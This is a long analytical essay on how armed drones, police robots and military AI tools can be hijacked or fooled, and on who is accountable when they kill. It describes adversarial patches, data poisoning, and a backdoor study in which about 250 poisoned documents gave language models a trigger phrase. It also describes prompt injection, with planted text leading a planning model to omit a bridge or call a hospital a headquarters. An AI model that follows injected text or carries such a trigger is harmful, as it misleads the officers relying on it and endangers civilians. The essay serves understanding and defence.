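If e is small enough, a person can't see the difference. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a lorry if the total is above zero. For one picture of a lorry, the total is 60. Changing one pixel by one step of brightness moves the total by only 0.01. But if the attacker changes every pixel by one step, each in the direction that lowers the total, it falls by 100, to −40, and the model no longer reports a lorry. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 1. Real models are far more complicated, but small changes can add up in them in much the same way.

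An enemy in the field usually can't edit the drone's images. He can only put something in the scene for the camera to film, such as a printed sheet on a lorry's roof. The pattern doesn't have to be invisible, but it has to keep working as the drone moves, the sun goes in and the printer gets some of the colours wrong. Researchers therefore look for a pattern that does well on average:

choose d to maximise the average of L(t(x + d), y) over many t

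Each t is one combination of angle, distance, lighting and printing error. A pattern that fooled the model from only one spot would score poorly on average.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used this method to make a 3D-printed toy turtle that a standard image classifier labelled a rifle in 82% of photographs from various angles. Any person would have seen a turtle. The researchers had full knowledge of the classifier and took the photographs from close up, and an enemy trying to fool a drone might have neither advantage.

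### How well such patterns work from the air

The higher the camera is, the harder the attack becomes, because the camera captures less detail. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) considers a pattern two metres wide and a camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 centimetres of ground. The pattern is about 36 pixels across, and detail smaller than a pixel blurs together. At twice the height, the pattern would be about 18 pixels across.

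Printed patterns meant to hide vehicles from aerial detectors have had mixed results in tests. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes tests with three cars, filmed from about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. Patterns on or around the cars cut the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present to between about 20% and 75% of normal. A fall to 20% might well hide a car, but a fall to 75% probably wouldn't.

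Woo and Lee's attacker knew everything about the detector, a 2018 design. Their table of physical results also cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new. In their digital tests, a random pattern on the roof reduced a standard accuracy score from 56 to 20, and a specially designed one reduced it to 6. Much of the drop therefore came from covering the roof, whatever the pattern.

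Shrestha and colleagues compared their patterns with control patterns of the same size for this reason. In simulation, the net success rate against object detectors never exceeded 2.6 percentage points, but it was higher for some models that outline vehicles pixel by pixel. When the team printed its decals and tested them physically, it detected no effect. The test was too small to rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the result doesn't show that the decals were useless.

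An enemy who doesn't have the drone's model must design a pattern against a substitute and hope that it also fools the drone. Such a pattern often works poorly on the drone because it exploits quirks that only the substitute has. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tried to solve this by designing camouflage for the whole surface of a car against several models at once. In physical tests, the camouflage succeeded about 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the group of detectors.

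Those are the highest success rates among these studies, but the car was a 1:18 scale model, roughly 25 centimetres long. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also reports camouflage that worked on unfamiliar detectors, but its physical test used a projector and scale models. Neither result shows how well camouflage would work on a full-size lorry filmed through haze by a vibrating drone. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that fog, rain and distance can hide the details that camouflage depends on, and that its effect varies a good deal between detectors.

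In the nearest test to a military target, Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, digitally added patterns to pictures of uncrewed attack boats as a shore camera might see them. The patterns hid the boats in up to 29% of attempts, and in fewer when the attacker knew less about the model. None of the 420 combinations tested made the software label a hostile boat as harmless.

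If a pattern hides a tank, the drone's owner loses a strike, but turning the drone on civilians would require the software to mistake something harmless for a target, as with the turtle. These aerial and maritime studies tested hiding, so they provide little evidence of how easily an enemy could create a false target.

### Decoys, disguises and captured drones

Simpler tricks may work better than printed patterns. Reifschneider notes that Houthi forces in Yemen have attacked ships with boats disguised as fishing boats, some carrying dummies as crew. An attacker could use a disguise like this to fool a camera or a human lookout, without knowing anything about the camera's software.

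People also fall for decoys. In 2022 The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers in Ukraine had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after surveillance drone crews spotted them. Autonomy may make this weakness more predictable, but it doesn't create it. Vignard quotes Scharre on "behavioral hacking", exploiting a system's predictable behaviour to trick it. Scaleout's demonstration drone could switch to any object with a higher score, so an enemy who knew the scores could try to lure it away with a fake missile launcher. A human pilot might also be fooled once, but could then warn other pilots.

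A captured drone can reveal the rules its software follows. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found the object-recognition code in the wreckage unencrypted and readable. An enemy who recovers the model can use it directly to design patterns that fool it, which is how researchers get many of their best results. Encryption would help, but an autonomous drone has to carry whatever it needs to unlock its own software. An army that loses hundreds of drones a week should assume that the enemy will eventually read the model on board.

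A pilot watching the video provides some protection against printed patterns designed to fool software, because she can still recognise a lorry with a patterned sheet on its roof.

### Tampering with the training data

An enemy could also corrupt the model before the drone takes off. The crudest kind of data poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which testers would probably notice. A hidden trigger is harder to find. The attacker adds training examples that teach the model to give the answer the attacker wants when it sees a particular sign, such as a coloured square, and to behave normally otherwise.

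In 2017 Gu and colleagues at New York University trained a traffic-sign detector that worked normally on ordinary signs but usually misidentified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. Such a model would pass an army's test on 5,000 pictures if none of them contained the sticker.

Poisoning a large model may not take a huge amount of tampered data. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI) published evidence of this in October 2025, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tampered documents taught the models to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in their input.

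About 250 documents were enough for an attacker at every model size, while 100 didn't work reliably. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so if the attacker had needed to control a fixed share of the data, attacking the largest model would have taken more than 5,000 documents.

The finding concerns language models, and the largest one was small by current standards. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior to teach. The experiment doesn't show whether a similar number of pictures would make a drone's vision model ignore one kind of vehicle. The attacker would also have to get those pictures into the training set, which is harder when an army uses its own archive than when developers collect text from the open internet. But armies also train models on footage from the front, and the enemy has some control over what appears in it.

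Poisoning can also make a semi-autonomous drone's tracking software lose a marked target, but a pilot still chooses that target. In an autonomous weapon, the poisoned model selects what to attack.

### Instructions hidden in what a planning tool reads

Armies have begun to use language models to summarise reports and draft plans. These models are vulnerable to prompt injection. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it has to read as one stream of text, and it can't always tell them apart, so it may follow a sentence in a document that is worded as an instruction.

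A planning tool might read intercepted messages, web pages and captured papers to suggest targets. An enemy who expects this could plant instructions to leave out a certain bridge or describe a hospital as a headquarters. He wouldn't need to break into the army's network, because the army would collect the text itself. An officer who read only the tool's summary might never see the planted instructions.

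Vignard warned in 2017 that enemies could manipulate decision aids in much the same way as autonomous weapons. There is no publicly known case of hidden text changing a military plan, though an army might well keep one secret. The danger depends on what the tool can do without a person. An officer can compare a drafted plan with other evidence, but if the tool sends coordinates straight to a drone, the hidden text could cause an attack.

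### One drone in three versions

Suppose a manufacturer sells a small attack drone in three versions. One needs its pilot throughout, one can finish an attack on a target the pilot has marked, and one searches an area alone and has no radio receiver:

| | Remotely operated | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider can attack | Radio link and pilot's computer | The same until the pilot marks a target, then mainly the camera and tracking software | Camera, recognition model, training data and mission plan |
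| What the attacker needs | A jammer within range to stop it; a flaw in the link or computer to command it | The same before the lock; afterwards smoke, or a pattern or decoy near the target | A good decoy, knowledge of the model, or access to the supplier or its data |
| Who could notice | The pilot, usually at once | The pilot, until the link fails | Possibly nobody until after the attack |
| Can someone recall it? | Yes, while the link works | Yes, until the link fails | No |

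An intruder at the supplier could send tampered software to any of these weapons, so autonomy doesn't remove that risk. An autonomous weapon may also still have a radio. The Swedish drone that chose its own target in January 2026 kept a live connection to a pilot, so an outsider could in principle have attacked both its radio link and its recognition software. A manufacturer can rule out attacks by radio only by leaving out the receiver, but then nobody can recall the drone.

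Vignard asked how operators would know that an autonomous weapon out of contact was working properly and that nobody had compromised it. She also asked whether they could fix a newly discovered flaw remotely, recall the weapon or at least shut it down. The longer the weapon stays in the field, the more time an enemy has to find a flaw and exploit it.

The semi-autonomous version limits this danger because it flies on its own only briefly. At 100 kilometres an hour, it travels less than 300 metres in its last ten seconds, towards a target a person has chosen. An autonomous drone that searches for two hours at the same speed covers 200 kilometres. An expert interviewed by UNN used the same distance as an example and warned that a system error along the way could make a drone a threat to its own side or to civilians.

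### When the total risk falls or rises

Autonomy moves a drone's attack surface from the radio link to the recognition software, its data and the people who supply them. It can make the drone both harder to stop and easier to misdirect.

Suppose an army launches 1,000 remotely operated drones. Jamming stops 400, and of the 600 that strike, 0.5%, or three, hit the wrong target. It then launches 1,000 autonomous drones. Jamming stops none of them and 950 strike, but errors and enemy tricks send 2%, or 19, to the wrong target. The autonomous drones make 58% more strikes, but about six times as many hit the wrong target. To keep the number of wrong strikes at three, they would need an error rate of about 0.3%, below the pilots' 0.5%.

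An army could instead launch fewer drones. About 632 autonomous drones would give it the same 600 strikes, but 12 of the drones would hit the wrong target. Autonomy reduces wrong strikes per attack only if software that an enemy is trying to deceive makes fewer mistakes than pilots do. Nobody has published wartime figures that would settle this.

On balance, autonomy makes a weapon harder to subvert when jamming is heavy, a cable won't reach, and the target looks and behaves unlike anything civilian, such as a warship in open sea. It helps if the drone searches a small area for a few minutes, because a deceived drone can then hit only what is there, and if it has a second sensor that works differently from its camera. In Reifschneider's simulations, a check on how fast a boat was approaching caught 94% to 95% of disguised boats heading straight for their target at 15 to 20 knots. Combined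 with a speed check, it raised false alarms for 12.3% of recreational traffic, and an attacker could avoid both checks by approaching slowly.

The risk rises when a drone searches for hours near civilians, when a whole fleet uses one model, and when the enemy has captured a copy. It rises further if both sides' machines react to each other faster than people can intervene. Vignard compares this with sudden stock-market crashes, in which trading programs trigger one another, and warns that an intruder might deliberately provoke a "flash conflict".

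Police have much less to gain from autonomy than armies do. A criminal might use a cheap jammer, but police seldom face anything like the electronic warfare in Ukraine, and an officer can often control a robot through a cable from the next room. Jamming therefore gives police little reason to let a robot choose whom to use force against.

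## Whether engineering can make these systems secure enough

Many of the intrusions described exploited flaws that engineers already know how to fix. Encryption would have stopped militants in Iraq from watching the Predators' video, and a password would have kept strangers out of many police cameras. But engineers have no reliable fix yet for the patterns and decoys that fool recognition models. Whether a machine is secure enough to arm depends on what each defence guarantees and what an intruder could still do if that defence failed.

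### What the main defences guarantee

A secure radio link between a pilot and a drone needs encryption, which stops eavesdroppers from reading messages, and authentication, which lets the drone check who sent a command. The pilot's controller and the drone share a secret key. The controller calculates a short code from the key and each command, and sends the code with the command. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. If the code is 128 bits long, someone without the key has about one chance in 3 × 10^38 of guessing it. Each command also carries a number that the drone accepts only once, so an outsider can't record "turn left" and play it back later.

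These protections do not prevent jamming, and they fail if an intruder gains access to the key. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a demonstration in which hackers entered a quadcopter through a flaw in its camera, overwrote the keys that protected its radio link and flew it back to their own base.

Digital signatures protect updates in a similar way. The maker signs each update with a private key, and the drone checks the signature with a public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. Secure start-up applies the same check each time the drone starts. A small program fixed in the chip checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and so on. The drone should also refuse older versions of its software, because an intruder could reinstall one with a known flaw.

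A valid signature shows only that someone with the maker's key approved the software. If an intruder inside the maker's network gets their own code signed, every drone will accept it. So it matters whether the false Quantum Systems update carried a valid signature.

Comparing sensors helps against spoofing. If the satellite receiver shows a drone drifting east while its camera and motion sensors show it hovering, the drone can ignore the receiver. The attacker then has to fool several sensors in a consistent way, which is harder but still possible.

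Machines that share what they detect can also check one another's reports. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tests a method for spotting false reports in such groups. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored at least 0.94 when the attack involved three objects, but as low as 0.80 when it involved one. The lower score matters because an attacker may need only one false report to hide a vehicle.

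Limits on area, time and ammunition reduce the harm an intruder can do once other defences have failed, provided the intruder can't remove them. A rule in the main program that keeps a drone inside one valley is useless once the intruder controls that program. Physical limits still apply, so a 20-minute battery runs out and a gun with ten rounds can fire only ten. Engineers can also put a limit in a separate program that the rest of the software can't change.

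### What DARPA proved about a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) in 2012 to find out how far such separation could go. The researchers used formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has a given property. A proof covers every possible input, whereas ordinary testing can miss the one that an attacker finds. A computer checks each step of the proof.

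Researchers in DARPA's HACMS programme worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA first gave professional hackers six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the programme's managers, reports that the hackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. They could also have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by developers of the new software.

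The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved these properties:

1. The software never misuses memory in the ways that many common attacks rely on.
2. The quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or that lacks the right credentials.
3. The motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter.

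Real aircraft nearly always contain some software that nobody has proved anything about, so the researchers added an ordinary camera program. They isolated it with seL4, a small program at the core of the computer. seL4 divides the computer into partitions and controls what each may read, change or send. Its developers had proved that code in one partition can't reach another except through channels the designers allow. The camera program had no direct route to the flight controls.

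The hackers tried again after each phase:

| Test | What the hackers had | What they managed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten quadcopter | Six weeks, all documents and source code, radio access only | Found no way in |
| Quadcopter and helicopter with seL4 | The same, plus administrator control of the camera partition | Destroyed the quadcopter's camera program but couldn't affect flight |
| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick used in maintenance | Compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect safe flight |

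During the 2017 test, Boeing's helicopter flew itself around hills in Arizona, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls. The helicopter had a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. Fisher and colleagues report that the geofence withstood malicious software introduced by a disloyal maintenance worker and through a tampered camera. This is good evidence that a limit can keep working after an intrusion. But a geofence depends on accurate position data, so false satellite signals might defeat it unless it also checks other sensors.

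One of the engineers, Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, claimed to have proof that the systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker", according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). That claim was too broad. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly and, until the later tests, that attackers had no physical access to the aircraft. The developers also assumed that the encryption was sound and excluded jamming. Their proofs didn't cover attacks that infer secrets from how long a computer takes to do something, and no single proof covered the whole aircraft. A proof that assumes correct hardware doesn't rule out attacks that exploit processor flaws. In January 2018, less than a year after the flight, researchers revealed two such flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, which let one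 program read another's data on common processors.

Tests of CompCert, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, suggest how mathematically verified software fails. Researchers found 325 bugs in several such translators, including CompCert. The bugs in CompCert were in a part nobody had verified and in its description of the hardware. The researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in the verified part and found none. Proofs seem to work very well where they apply, so attackers have to look for mistakes in the assumptions behind them.

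DARPA's HACMS programme is the best evidence that engineers can make an aircraft's flight controls extremely hard to hijack. DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since, but it is describing its own programme, and a foreign intelligence service would have much longer than the six weeks the testers had. None of the programme's proofs covered choosing a target.

The amount of work that proof requires is another obstacle. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more. Engineers can avoid most of that work by proving only the parts that everything else depends on. Boeing's engineers, who weren't specialists in proof, did most of the work on the helicopter.

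### Why nobody can do the same for a recognition model

A proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody can state exactly which arrangements of pixels show an enemy lorry. Researchers can sometimes prove something narrower about one image, that small changes to it won't alter the model's answer. With f as the model, and x and d again as the image and the change, they try to prove:

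f(x + d) = f(x) for every d in which no pixel changes by more than e

If each of 10,000 pixels can get one step brighter, get one step darker or stay the same, the proof has to cover about 10^4,771 versions of the image. Researchers have ways to avoid checking them one by one, but these methods get slower or less conclusive as models grow. Even a successful proof covers only these small changes to one image, so it doesn't apply to the next photograph or to a lorry under a tarpaulin.

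Developers are meanwhile putting much larger models into weapons. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes a test in California by the company Scout AI. Somebody typed a command, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models with about 10 billion each. A drone then found and blew up an unarmed truck with no further human intervention, so by this account it was an autonomous weapon. Nothing like the seL4 proof exists for models anywhere near that size, although parameters and lines of code aren't directly comparable.

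Developers therefore have to harden models and test them, but many defences that did well in tests failed once attackers studied them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) got round all thirteen published defences it examined. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) reduced the accuracy of a model protected by AI-Guardian to 0%. The attacker had chosen AI-Guardian partly because it was obviously insecure, and the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, but reviewers at a leading security conference had accepted the paper proposing it.

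A more durable method is adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data so that the model learns to resist them. *ARMOR++* (2026) tested it on a model that detects fake images. The strongest older attack fooled the hardened model about 6% of the time, while AI agents that chose and combined attacks fooled it about 20% of the time. The agents hadn't adapted their attack to the defence, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. A model that detects vehicles could be easier or harder to fool than the one tested.

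### GARD and SABER

DARPA tried to solve this problem with a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and the programme was meant to produce defences against broad categories of attack. Its researchers released a platform for testing defences, a software toolbox, a set of images for studying printed patterns, and training material.

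GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 financial year. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Those tools make it easier to find a model's weaknesses, but they don't guarantee that it will resist deception.

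DARPA's newer programme, SABER, is assembling a team to attack AI-enabled military vehicles under realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* states that most earlier attacks took place in simulations or controlled settings, and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". US policy already requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, but *White paper* (2026) points out that testing a model in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves when an enemy is present.

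DARPA's SABER programme plans to spend nine months attacking self-driving ground vehicles and then do the same with drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The attackers will have to deal with several sensors at once, as *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (DARPA, 2025) lists colour cameras and a laser scanner on the ground vehicle, and colour and thermal cameras on the drone. They will also look for weaknesses outside the recognition model, because the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, thinks the sensors, data links and development process are vulnerable too.

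DARPA does not appear to have published any results. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for work that includes field tests. DARPA had already declared the self-driving software from its RACER programme, the source of SABER's ground vehicle, ready for military use in January, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). The Pentagon is therefore offering the software to users before publishing what a capable attacker could do to it. This is less worrying than arming an untested machine would be, because RACER is about driving across rough country.

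Armies can make some progress before a provably reliable model exists. They can run an unproven model in its own partition and use proven software to control whether the weapon may fire at a given place and time. An enemy could still trick the model into picking the wrong truck, but only inside the area people had chosen.

### How a shut-off command can help an attacker

A remote shut-off lets a person stop a machine that has malfunctioned or been hacked, but it also gives attackers another command to send. One flaw in the Vision 60 robot dog let an outsider trigger its emergency stop. An enemy who could do that to a hundred armed robots would disable a whole unit.

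Designers can authenticate the command, but they also have to decide what the machine does when it receives no signal. If it stops only when told to, a jammer can block the order, and the HACMS proof about valid messages applies only to messages that arrive. If it instead needs fresh permission every minute to keep operating, anyone with a jammer can stop it.

Police could usually accept a robot that stops when it loses contact, since officers are nearby and can take over. An army under heavy jamming could lose most of its fleet that way. The army might do better with drones whose permission to fire expires after ten minutes but which can still fly home. It could also require two people to restart a weapon but only one to stop it, because a false "stop" command usually does less harm than a false "fire" command.

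The shut-off must also work when an intruder controls the main software, for example by cutting the weapon's power through a separate circuit. A single shut-off key for the whole fleet would be convenient, but anyone who stole it could disable every machine at once. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the original quadcopter's maker probably cared more about ensuring someone could always control it than about keeping strangers out.

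### AI on both sides, and who installs the fix first

AI systems can now find many software flaws without much human help. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models completed its apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. That measurement is a year old, so models can probably do more now. Defenders can use the same ability. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them.

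In a 2026 contest, Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 AI agents against ten teams of eight college students. Each team defended a live network from professional hackers, who also used AI agents. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that the AI team finished seventh of 11, with little help from Anthropic's staff. One contest can't show whether AI favours attackers or defenders, but a defence that needs little human help and beats four student teams would be useful to a police department with no security specialist. US Army Cyber Command has mapped out a protection team made entirely of AI agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

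Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if they also install the fix. Lieutenant General Chris Eubank, who leads the command, distinguishes "human speed, machine speed and organizational speed" in DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. Organisational speed is probably the biggest problem for armies and police. A software firm can often repair its own servers within hours, but an army has to check that an update won't make a weapon fail, then get it to machines that may be at the front or in storage. A small police department may not know that an update exists.

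Attackers can study a published fix to work out what flaw it repairs, then attack anybody who hasn't installed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this used to take them 60 days and AI cuts it to one:

| | Days to install the fix | Days exposed when attackers need 60 | Days exposed when attackers need 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Army | 90 | 30 | 89 |
| Small police department | 180 | 120 | 179 |

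The firm is no worse off, while the army's exposure roughly triples. AI that finds flaws before release would help all three, because nobody would have to install a fix. AI could also make proofs easier to produce. A computer checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

### How much assurance would be enough

An army would need about 600 fleet-years without a shared compromise to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one was below 0.5%, so it would have to rely on the design instead.

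If armies and police may arm hackable machines only within limits, those limits need the strongest assurance. Engineers should prove that no other software on the machine can change the limits or fire the weapon without a valid command, as DARPA's HACMS program did for flight controls. Independent attackers who are given the source code and control of the least secure partition should be unable to get past the limits, and they should try again after every major change. Each group of machines should have its own keys, and commanders should disarm any machine that hasn't received an urgent fix.

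The army would then have to assume that an intruder controls everything inside the limits, including the recognition model, and ask whether it could accept the result. It probably could if the weapon were a gun that can fire only at objects high over open sea. No amount of encryption would make the worst case acceptable for a drone that is allowed to attack anything in a city for two hours. Most small police departments couldn't run the tests or install fixes quickly enough, so they would have to leave their robots unarmed.

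No level of assurance would satisfy people who believe that a machine that can be hacked should never be armed. An armed machine has to accept commands from somebody, at least before launch, and an intruder can bribe that person or steal their key. Better engineering might cut the yearly chance of a shared compromise, in which 200 machines attack at once, from 0.5% to 0.05%, but that is still one in 2,000.

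## Who answers when an automated system harms someone or is hijacked

Even well-protected machines will sometimes kill people nobody meant to harm, because of a mistake or an intrusion. The victims' families will want to know who is to blame, who has to explain what happened, and who has to pay compensation. Philosophers mostly discuss the responsibility gap, the claim that no person can fairly be blamed for a harm that an autonomous machine caused. Families are more likely to face an accountability gap, in which nobody in practice has to explain the harm or pay for it, even if someone is morally to blame.

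If a hacker steers a drone into a crowd, most of the blame clearly belongs to him, but the police may never find him.

### Programmer, commander, machine

People usually blame whoever had control of a machine, which means the user if it worked normally and the maker if it was defective. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that this division of blame fails for machines that keep learning after they are sold. He imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. The maker didn't program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody controls them well enough to deserve the blame.

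*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) examines the problem in war, using a hypothetical case in which an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a person had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are responsible. They may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, in which case the army accepted the risk. And if the weapon really makes its own decisions, the programmers can't foresee all of them. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

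It is more natural to hold the commander who ordered the mission responsible, since armies already do this with officers when shells land in the wrong place. But Sparrow thinks this becomes less fair the more autonomous the weapon is. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes his objection that officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control".

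That leaves the machine itself. Sparrow rejects holding it responsible because it can't suffer, and he thinks punishment makes no sense without suffering. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this for very sophisticated robots, but no robots that sophisticated are in use.

Sparrow adds that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. By this argument, armies shouldn't use these weapons, even if the weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

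### Blame for launching it

The most convincing reply to Sparrow is that the commander had control, because she decided whether to launch the weapon. Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that Sparrow wrongly assumes commanders can't control whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A commander who can't predict what the weapon will do in a particular street can still prevent the harm by not launching it.

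Suppose testers have told a commander that a weapon attacks the wrong target in 2% of missions. If she orders 100 missions, there is an 87% chance of at least one wrongful attack. She can't know which mission will go wrong, but she can hardly claim afterwards that a wrongful attack was unforeseeable.

Sparrow's argument also depends on a machine being independent enough to relieve people of blame, but not so independent that it deserves blame itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects his argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Today's weapons make the objection stronger, since a drone that matches camera images to a list of vehicles is much more like an artillery shell than a grown-up child.

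Several people can also share the blame. An engineer may have skipped a test, a minister may have rushed the purchase and an officer may have chosen a crowded area. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* quotes Ann-Katrien Oimann and Adriana Salatino, who describe these weapons as systems that include the people who develop and use them. With several people involved, at least one probably did something wrong, but each person's fault may be too small to justify a serious punishment.

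Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone, such as a general, could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machines did, in return for the prestige of high office. This would give the general a strong reason to be careful. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty, and a government might welcome having a scapegoat.

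In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argues that it is unclear when responsibility gaps occur, and that neither their supposed consequences nor the rules of just war give much reason for concern. People already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. Oimann's 2023 survey of the debate groups philosophers by their disagreements over whether the gap matters, whether it is new and whether anyone can solve it.

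Königs is probably right that an occasional death without a culprit isn't a reason to ban a weapon that saves many lives. His argument is weaker if armies learn to use the machine as an excuse. Santoni de Sio (2021) divides the problem into four gaps, including blame and public accountability, meaning whether officials have to explain themselves. A commander might deserve little blame for a drone's mistake and still owe the victims a full account.

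### What the law of war can punish

To convict someone of a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors normally have to prove that the defendant meant to cause the harm or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. An officer who sends an autonomous drone to kill civilians is as guilty as one who shoots them with a rifle. If she sends it to attack tanks and it hits a bus, she probably isn't guilty, even if she was careless. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard, recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

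Under command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty of crimes they didn't order, if they knew or should have known that troops under their control were committing them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires somebody else to have committed a crime. A drone can't commit one because it has no guilty mind, so a colonel who fails to stop a malfunctioning drone doesn't fit the offence well. If a lieutenant uses the drone to murder people and the colonel ignores it, the doctrine applies as usual.

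Oxford Political Review argues that autonomous weapons obscure command responsibility without eliminating it, because people still choose the weapons' tasks and limits. That argument holds morally, but a prosecutor still has to prove an offence that is in the statute.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes reparation if they break international law, even if nobody had a guilty mind. After the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from landmines. Nobody was controlling the mines when they exploded, but the commission still held Eritrea responsible for laying them. A state whose army releases an autonomous weapon is in a similar position.

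However, the state is responsible only if it broke a rule. If its forces took every feasible precaution and killed civilians by mistake, it generally owes the victims nothing. Even when it did break a rule, victims seldom have anywhere to sue, because foreign courts usually refuse to judge a state's military operations.

Families of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's weapon system. An American appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because the law bars suits over combat activities. The United States later paid $61.8 million for the victims' families in a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability.

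### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children.

A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But the planners used Maven, an AI decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data to help people choose and coordinate attacks.

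The fullest account of what went wrong is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the intelligence record still classified it as military. Commercial satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017 and a football pitch in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

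More than 1,000 targets were due for attack in the first 24 hours. Maven shortened work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff at US Central Command expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Hegseth had also cut the command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

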